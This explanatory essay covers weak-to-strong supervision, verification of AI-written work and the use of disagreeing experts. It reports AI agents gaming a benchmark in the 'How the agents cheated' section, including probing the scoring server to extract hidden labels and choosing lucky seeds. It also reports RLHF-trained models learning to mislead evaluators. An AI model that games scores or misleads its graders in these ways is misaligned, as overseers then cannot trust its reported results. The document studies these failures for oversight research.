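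The proof has three main assumptions. First, the student must be able to learn a rule that gives the correct answers. Second, it must find the learnable rule that best fits the supervisor's labels across all cases, not just in a limited sample. Third, any blend of two learnable rules must also be learnable, which holds if training changes only the model's last layer. The student's answers are then as close to the supervisor's as it can get, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the result.

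Suppose a courier charges €2 per kilometre, and half the trips are 1 km and half are 2 km. The correct prices are €2 and €4. The student knows that price is proportional to distance but must learn the rate from a supervisor who quotes the wrong prices. It picks the rate whose prices come closest to the quotes.

| Quotes for 1 km and 2 km | Supervisor's error | Rate the student learns | Disagreement | Student's error |
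|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4 and €3 | 2.5 | €2 per km | 2.5 | 0 |
| €3 and €6 | 2.5 | €3 per km | 0 | 2.5 |
| €5 and €5 | 5 | €3 per km | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| €6 and €2 | 10 | €2 per km | 10 | 0 |

The supervisor that quotes €4 and €3 is wrong by €2 and €1, so its mean squared error is (4 + 1) ÷ 2, or 2.5. No single rate gives both quotes, and the rate that fits them best happens to be the correct one. The supervisor that quotes €3 and €6 has the same error, but its quotes fit a higher rate exactly, so the student learns that rate instead. The least accurate supervisor has an error of 10, yet the student trained on its quotes makes no errors.

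In the courier case, the student's error equals the supervisor's error minus their disagreement. In general, the student's error can be lower than this, or higher if the student can't represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues trained a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, the accuracy the student lost roughly matched its disagreement with the stronger model. So a developer can't conclude that a student has improved just because it disagrees with its supervisor.

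The relationship held roughly in experiments that predicted properties of molecules. One dataset measured how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For the best of eight supervisors on that dataset, the supervisor's error minus its disagreement with its student was 0.90, and the student's error was 1.07. All eight students did slightly worse than the simple formula allows, which can happen because real students learn from limited data and may not be able to represent the truth exactly. Charikar and colleagues give a second version of the result that adds terms for both problems.

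Their proof did not cover classification, such as sorting answers into correct and incorrect. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, measuring the two models' disagreement by comparing the probabilities they assign to each answer.

### What newer theory adds

Several earlier explanations of how a student can outperform its weaker teacher assume that the student has an advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three such advantages: the student can represent more, its training penalises complicated answers more heavily, or its training stops before it learns the teacher's mistakes. The paper examines whether the student needs any of them.

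Two other papers from 2026 study simplified networks that can be analyzed mathematically. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's bias from its variance, the part of its error that would change if it had learned from a different sample. When variance dominates, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as models and datasets grow. This fits the finding that students can overcome a teacher's random mistakes. Students can correct bias only under further conditions.

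Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. When it does, cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. But this depends on the target and on when training stops, and in some cases the student doesn't improve at all. The results show that such gains are possible, but these networks are much simpler than language models, so developers can't assume they will see the same gains.

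*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a developer choosing among several weak supervisors can make a serious mistake by picking the most accurate one, at least when the student learns in a simple linear way. In the courier table, for example, the supervisor with an error of 10 is a better teacher than the one with an error of 2.5, because the smaller error looks like a higher rate. A company hiring people to rate a model's answers might therefore do better with raters who make many unrelated mistakes than with slightly more accurate raters who share one bias.

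### What the student could do without its teacher

A high PGR doesn't show that the supervisor steered the student, because the formula leaves out what the student could do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University, reports this baseline for students trained on multiple-choice questions about science and social situations. In one case, the weak teacher scored 43.1% and the ceiling was 81.2%. The student scored 73.8% with no training and 74.7% after training on the teacher's labels.

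The trained student's PGR is 0.83, but the untrained student's would already be 0.81. The teacher's labels added less than one percentage point to the student's score. If steering means getting the student to do something it would not otherwise have done, this teacher hardly steered it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a better measure for this purpose, which starts from the untrained student's score. By that measure, the teacher produced 12% of the possible improvement.

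They raised that to 96% by discarding labels that were probably wrong. A small network estimated how likely each answer was to be correct from the teacher's internal activity as it answered, and the student learned only from the labels with the highest estimates. Across eight combinations of teacher and student, this method matched training on correct labels in five and beat it in one.

The network learned to recognise correct answers from the teacher's internal activity by training on correctly labelled questions from a different test. Its estimates generalised well to new questions in the same format, but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. The method therefore needs correct answers from a closely related task. If the teacher were a person, it would also need a substitute for the teacher's internal activity.

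### When Claude agents took over the research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak teacher was an open model with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was an open model with about 4 billion. The models' main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

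Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for a combined 800 hours over five days. They proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared results and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question and combines its label with the student's prediction. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better. The teacher picks B, but it is right only 60% of the time on questions like this one. The chance that A is better is then (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the method still favours A. It trains the student on these estimates, then uses the improved student to revise them. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for choosing the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped.

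The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send their predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. The correct labels therefore guided the whole search. The PGR of 0.97 shows that a very good method exists for these two models, but not that anyone could have found it using only the weak teacher's labels.

### How much direction the agents needed

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. They also ran nine agents without starting points. Those agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

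In development runs, agents did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full experiments before testing whether an idea made sense. With no prescribed steps, they tried small experiments first. Agents also did much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The researchers did not repeat these comparisons at full scale, so the results are weaker evidence than the main result.

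These findings fit the August experiment on bad behaviour, in which Chen and colleagues found that human ideas did not help the agents. An overseer may be able to help by sending agents in different directions, even without knowing which is best. That takes some knowledge of the field, but much less than designing the experiments.

### How the agents cheated

The agents found ways to raise their scores that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. On coding problems, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the program and used the result as the answer. Agents also trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

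In the cleverest trick, an agent extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing its prediction for only one question and checking whether its score went up. If the score rose, the new prediction was correct. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, and that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. That supports the common assumption that judging is easier than doing, but the judges were specialists who had built the test themselves. Someone who knew less about machine learning could have mistaken a PGR close to 1 for success.

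In the August follow-up, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of agents at work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic's researchers think the review caught most of the cheating, because the agents' attempts still tend to show in their written reasoning. They warn that this may not be true of later models.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The agents' best method transferred fairly well to tasks they had not worked on, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. That method relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate on coding than on mathematics.

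The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that had scored 0.78. They think it failed because the base model showed preferences between the answers that were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, so a better way of asking might have revealed more. A single attempt can't settle whether the approach works on large models, but we would expect this failure if the student has to supply most of the knowledge.

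### The expert who knows what the manager meant

Burns and colleagues hoped their student model would pick up what its supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's errors. A lawyer does something similar when a business owner asks for a clause so that "nobody can ever sue us". No clause can do that, but the lawyer knows from many earlier clients that people who say this usually want to limit what a dispute could cost them, and so drafts a cap on damages.

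The comparison makes it plausible that a weaker overseer can direct a stronger system with faulty instructions, as long as the system can work out their purpose. The owner would have less success with a lawyer who had never handled a contract dispute, just as the production test failed with a model that had no clear preferences.

It also suggests that this will fail when the judge makes the same mistake consistently. Suppose the owner asks for harsh penalty clauses in every contract, wrongly believing that courts will always enforce them. After fifty contracts, a lawyer who could see only the requests might reasonably conclude that the owner likes harsh penalties. A model that learns from labels has the same problem, because a consistent mistake looks the same as a preference. People who rate AI answers make some mistakes consistently, so this is likely to matter in practice.

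A lawyer can ask a client what a clause is for, but the student model in these experiments can't ask its supervisor what a label was meant to capture. Ordinary training also penalises the student for departing from a label, even a wrong one, so it outperforms its supervisor partly because it copies the supervisor imperfectly. A model that becomes good at predicting its grader may learn to give answers the grader will approve instead of doing the task, just as a lawyer paid only for matching the client's wording would have a reason to write a useless clause.

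### When nobody has the correct answers

Researchers can calculate PGR because they know the correct answers, which they hide from the student. Without those answers, they could not score the supervisor or the student, or train the ceiling model. But a weak overseer most needs to know how well training worked on tasks where nobody has the answers.

The courier example shows how much remains unknown. Suppose the supervisor quotes €5 for both trips, so the student learns a rate of €3 per kilometre. An observer who sees only the quotes and the student's prices can calculate the disagreement as 2.5.

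- If the true rate is €2 per kilometre, training has halved the error from 5 to 2.5, for a PGR of 0.5.
- If the true rate is €3 per kilometre, training has cut the error from 2.5 to zero, for a PGR of 1.
- If the courier really charges €5 for any trip, the supervisor was right all along and training has raised the error from zero to 2.5.

The observer would see the same numbers in all three cases. If they knew the price was proportional to distance, they could rule out the last case and be sure the student had improved. But they still could not tell whether it had closed half the gap or all of it.

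Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't reliably show whether training on a supervisor's answers helped the student. They construct two cases in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the student's answers are all identical, but the correct answers differ. Training on a supervisor's answers raises the average squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one case and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A procedure that uses no correct labels can't tell the two cases apart, so in one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helped.

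A few correct labels can make a large difference. Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, but not on how complex the students are. An overseer could therefore pay specialists to label a random sample of cases and leave the rest to the weak supervisor.

The sample still has to be large enough to estimate the PGR precisely. Suppose the supervisor's 60% and the ceiling's 90% are known exactly, and the student gets 75 out of 100 sampled questions right. The student's true score could easily be 8 or 9 points higher or lower, so the PGR could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. With the same score on 2,500 questions, the range would shrink to about 0.44 to 0.56.

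The specialists may also be able to settle only the easier cases, and success on those may not carry over to the hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without that training, and sometimes slightly worse.

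## Checking finished work

Specialists who label a sample of a model's answers must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Checking can be easy for one person and hard for another, so the common assumption that it is easier than producing the answers may not hold for every overseer. A mathematician may find it easier to check a proof than to write one, but an overseer who could not have written the proof also needs checking it to be easy. Much of the evidence concerns people or models that check work at their own level.

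In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, three models wrote solutions and then marked each step of their own work as right or wrong. A model that approved every step would agree with human annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. All three models agreed with the annotators more often than that, but this doesn't show that a weaker model could have checked the same proofs. On some tasks, models seem better at producing answers than at verifying them, according to work by West and colleagues cited in *The Future of Facts* (2026).

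### Work that a machine can check

Overseers are in the best position when a machine can check the work. The accountant could run the late-fee program on the March accounts without knowing any programming. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so an overseer can accept a Lean proof without following it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results came with Lean versions (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*).

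Someone still has to make sure the computer checked the right thing. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim a person cares about from the artefact a machine checks, such as a formal theorem or a script. The machine's check may be completely reliable, but the artefact may not match the claim. In one Lean version of an argument about fluid flow, an estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original text had *m* + 4. If a translation puts "prime" where the author wrote "odd", Lean can still process the statement, but a proof of it won't cover 9, which is odd but not prime.

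Eigner and colleagues build on work by Bastounis and colleagues, who proved that no algorithm can always detect an unfaithful translation. A person therefore has to compare the original statement with its translation. That takes much less work than checking the proof, and may suit someone with interactional expertise, because it requires understanding the theorem but not knowing how to prove it.

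Other work can't be checked by machine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. People do some fuzzy tasks easily, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus. They make systematic errors on others, including many in AI safety research, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

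### Checking code by reading it

Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. They are usually much shorter than the program itself, so some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of whole AI-written programs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested whether people can do this by showing 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with AI-written assertions and asking whether each assertion was correct.

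The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, so their approval was weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If half of all assertions were wrong, 59% of those they approved would be right (0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.51)), compared with 50% of assertions picked at random. The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

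Programmers' accuracy in judging correct and incorrect assertions differed most for a function that returns the items two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion raised an error on some correct results when an item appeared twice in one of the original lists. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

Plain English explanations did not help, even when accurate. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people did worse than with an exact explanation and felt more confident than with no explanation. More experienced programmers were no more accurate. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would probably write fewer bad ones, but their mistakes would not necessarily be easier to see.

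### Defects that pass the tests

People can check a program more thoroughly by running it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others, and contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch, in the remaining two. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

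One task was to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's program ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a €50 charge and a €50 refund for the same member would have seen a total of €50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each attempt to fix a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects for which the researchers had results (39%).

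| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested something that could go wrong in this particular task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test, for example by reading the code. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so most failures did not come from laziness. Participants most often failed at deciding what to test. Many reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. Those who produced evidence of the defect fixed it about three-quarters of the time, although in five cases they misread the evidence.

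Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. With two silent defects per person, one more fix by a beginner would have raised the beginners' rate by eight percentage points. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The skill result seems to conflict with Kaufman and Murali, who found no benefit from experience. Perhaps skill helps people more when they can design and run tests than when they only read, much as the better-informed markers did better in Collins's test.

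Confidence was a poor guide to whether a participant had found the defect. In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to fix a defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative, but only compared with their own usual rating. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

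The 39% depended heavily on the defect, so it is not a general rate for programmers. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Some participants also said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been real.

### How long a warning lasts

Participants fixed about two-fifths of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come first. After a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came immediately afterwards, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. This suggests that one success is enough to restore an overseer's trust, but the 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

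If the effect is real, overseers will find it harder to stay alert as agents improve, because they will see fewer failures. The accountant might watch the program closely after it double-charged 25 customers, then stop after a month without visible errors.

Learning about their own misses may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they better recognised what the results meant. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since everyone did the second set of tasks after the first. Their confidence did not become more accurate.

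### Making an agent's work easier to review

Developers could also try to help overseers by showing an agent's work more clearly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

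The second study compared three types of summary for finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between types of summary, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than mistakes in carrying it out.

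For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full display, with links to the evidence for each item. Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with participants judging 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one.

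A study this small could easily miss a moderate gain in accuracy. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. But a plausible reason for the extra confidence is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. A checklist filled in this way can make the work look more thoroughly checked without adding independent evidence.

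The best way to present evidence may also depend on the question. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI-generated answers. Showing a few relevant passages from the source was a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks, but people may do better with the whole document for complex ones. An overseer who sees only selected passages has to trust that whoever selected them left out nothing important.

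### What happens when approval is the reward

None of the work judged in these studies came from a model trained specifically to get past the participants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, often using a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

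Researchers trained small language models on two tasks: answering a question about a long story and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could run their own tests.

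| Task and reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

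After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their work, but the work was correct only slightly more often. On stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On programs, they wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on work from before training, so less effort doesn't explain the results.

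In December 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published serious doubts about this experiment, which also appear in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reproduced the training for one of the two story setups, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model saw none of the story. As a result, the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by sounding correct.

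Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (guessing would give 50%). They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, though they found that that experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original study's first author told them that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say that this has happened in real products.

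The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. But neither version of the experiment tests the case that matters most to a weaker overseer, where the model knows the story and the judge does not. The original hid most of the story from both, and the corrected one showed it to both. Researchers could test this case by giving the full story only to the model, then measuring whether training makes the model more accurate or only more persuasive.

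### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives five reasons to expect that people will miss more errors in alignment research done by AI systems than in research done by people. Such errors matter more in this field because developers can't safely find them by trial and error.

Human research doesn't set a very high standard. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. The 2024 RLHF experiment passed peer review, and its faults emerged only when other people reran the code. Reviewers already miss errors in AI research, so each reason has to show that they would miss more than they do now.

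**Selection for approval.** Training on human feedback tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Human researchers also try to please reviewers, but a model may train on far more ratings than a scientist receives in a career. The corrected RLHF experiment suggests that this pressure does less harm when the reward can distinguish right from wrong, so the danger should be greatest on fuzzy tasks. Some indirect evidence comes from *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which reports that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent quality than human ideas do once someone carries them out. Selection for appearance would explain this, but the models might simply know less about what works in practice.

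**Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model it is testing that this is a test. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it. But reviewers can still catch mistakes they didn't anticipate. Nobody predicted how Anthropic's agents would cheat in the April experiment on weak supervision, yet the researchers caught them. Once reviewers know about a mistake, they can search for it automatically in all later work. The argument that unfamiliar mistakes escape review is most convincing for new models, and for clues that people can't perceive, such as subtle features of a text that let a model recognise who wrote it.

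**Correlated errors.** Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Human scientists share assumptions too, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they widely believed in an ether that carried light. But copies of one model may share more of them, because they have the same training and weights. As some evidence of this, nearly all the methods Anthropic's agents used to reduce sycophancy relied on the same published technique. Similar methods make shared errors more likely, though not certain.

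AI systems can produce more research than people can read, as OpenAI's 719 manuscripts show, and reviewers under pressure may check each paper less carefully. Reading a random sample carefully would help. If 5% of the manuscripts had a serious error that a careful reader would recognise, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. That would warn the overseer but would not identify the faulty papers outside the sample. AI reviewers could read every paper, but *AI for Auto-Research* reports that automated reviews can be coherent and still miss decisive flaws. Overseers could also ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then they would depend on the agent's choice.

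**Arguments people cannot follow.** The solution to a hard safety problem might use concepts that no person understands. In mathematics, Lean can verify a proof that nobody has followed, as long as people understand the statement it proves. But "this model will behave safely" has no agreed formal statement, and a person would have to judge whether any formal version captured what they meant by safety, which is another fuzzy task. For arguments that can't be formalized, this is the most serious of the five reasons, because more time or better habits for reviewers would not solve it.

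None of these comparisons comes from a direct test. Researchers could run one by giving reviewers equally serious errors from human and AI research, mixed with sound work, and comparing how many of each kind of error the reviewers catch.

### A procedure for checking

An overseer can use the same idea to find out how good their own checking is. Checking works best if they write down the requirements before looking at the finished work, because people tend to adjust their standards to what they receive. One participant in the Magentic-UI study asked for all the tuna appetisers on a website, got five of the six, and decided that was probably good enough. Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim with an easier one. Better checking doesn't reduce the effort of writing the list because, as *The Novelty Bottleneck*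 (2026) points out, someone who can tell whether an output is correct may still not know what the correct output is.

The overseer then derives at least one test from each requirement and works out the right result before running it. This addresses the stage where most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* went wrong. The accountant's list for the late-fee program might start like this:

| Requirement | Test | Error to plant |
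|---|---|---|
| Invoices more than 30 days overdue get a 2% fee | Enter one invoice 30 days overdue and one 31 days overdue; only the later one gets a fee | Charge from day 30 |
| No customer pays the same fee twice | Run the program twice; the total stays the same | Remove the check for existing fees |
| A refunded invoice gets no fee | Refund one invoice in full and run the program again | Ignore refunds |
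| Only staff can see who owes money | Ask a specialist to try to open the files from outside | Save a copy where anyone can open it |

The accountant can write all four requirements but needs help with the test for privacy. The tests are also worth checking. Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one detail that ought to matter and running the tests again. If the accountant changes the fee in the program from 2% to 3% and every test still passes, none of them checks the size of the fee.

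Next, someone other than the checker plants known errors in some copies of the program and leaves others untouched. The checker should not know how many errors there are or which copies contain them. The untouched copies show how often the checker raises false alarms, which matters because a checker who rejected everything would catch every error. Afterwards the checker sees which errors they missed, since that kind of feedback may be why participants in *Looks Fine to Me* aimed their checks better.

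Suppose the accountant catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. With only 20 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If the same checks also find six real errors, a rough estimate of the total is 6 ÷ 0.6, or ten, which leaves four undiscovered. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder to find, because people can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of, so four is better treated as a minimum.

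The accountant should also count each kind of error separately. An overall catch rate of 60% could mean catching all ten wrong fees but only two of ten data leaks. The accountant can then keep checking the fees and pay the security specialist to look for leaks. The specialist should first be tested on a few planted leaks too.

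## Using experts who disagree

Suppose the accountant pays two security specialists to examine the late-fee program. One reports that an outsider could use it to reach the customer list, and the other says the company's firewall would prevent this. The accountant knows too little about networks to settle this alone. But the disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one specialist is wrong, which a single confident report would not have shown.

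In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two rival experts while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

| Evidence | What the accountant could find out | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether each specialist can answer the other's objections | A polished speaker can seem better informed |
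| Agreement from other experts | How many other specialists take each side | They may all rely on one source |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | Who trained and certified each specialist | The accountant must also decide whether to trust the assessors |
| Interests and biases | Whether either specialist profits from the advice | Both may profit, or the whole field may share a bias |
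| Track records | Whose earlier warnings proved right | Records are often unavailable |

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people in the field can check it and exoteric if a novice can check it too. Most of what the specialists say about the firewall will be esoteric, so the accountant can't judge it directly but can watch how they argue. If one specialist answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes that as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. The evidence is weak, because an answer can seem adequate until someone asks the right question. Barish's answer about noise at LIGO would have satisfied most listeners before Collins asked about power recycling.

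An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of who is an expert, since novices can sometimes check a claim later that only experts could judge when it was made. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone outside on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who has confirmed a few people's expertise this way can then ask them about other experts.

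### Jurors and other lay judges

Jurors face Goldman's problem whenever both sides in a trial call expert witnesses. A juror can't investigate a witness's record, and a well-coached witness may sound more knowledgeable than one who knows more. An expert who regularly testifies for defendants also has a financial reason to give strong testimony for them. US courts therefore consult the views of other experts before jurors hear scientific evidence. From 1923 to 1993, courts asked whether the method behind the testimony had gained general acceptance in its field. Judges have since weighed other criteria too, such as peer review.

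*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that even judges with legal training rely too heavily on the first information they receive and make errors in statistical reasoning.

Their own experiment tested how lay people choose between two advocates. Each of 369 participants read an AI-written argument about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides could use only facts from the story. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's case to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by making it longer or adding jargon or a logical fallacy. The side they rewrote was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

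The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which tricks worked. The average may be higher than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because the researchers kept only rewritten arguments that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models.

Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the same order throughout each one, so the culprit may have been easier to identify in two of them. Overall, participants did little better than chance on a task that needs no technical knowledge, though the researchers had made it hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty.

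Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This doesn't prove that telling jurors to look for physical evidence would help, but the instruction would be easy to try.

### How much agreement is worth

The accountant could ask a third specialist and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on whether the advisers make their mistakes independently.

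Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

| How the three advisers err | How often the majority is right | How often they are right when all three agree |
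|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Together on half the questions, independently on the rest | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| Always together | 80% | 80% |
| Always in pairs | 70% | 100% |

In the last row, exactly two advisers are wrong on 30% of the questions. Each adviser is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong 30% of the time, so a majority can be less reliable than any one of its members.

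Goldman makes a similar point about a guru whose followers repeat whatever the guru says. If X already believes a claim H, Y's agreement adds evidence only when

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false)

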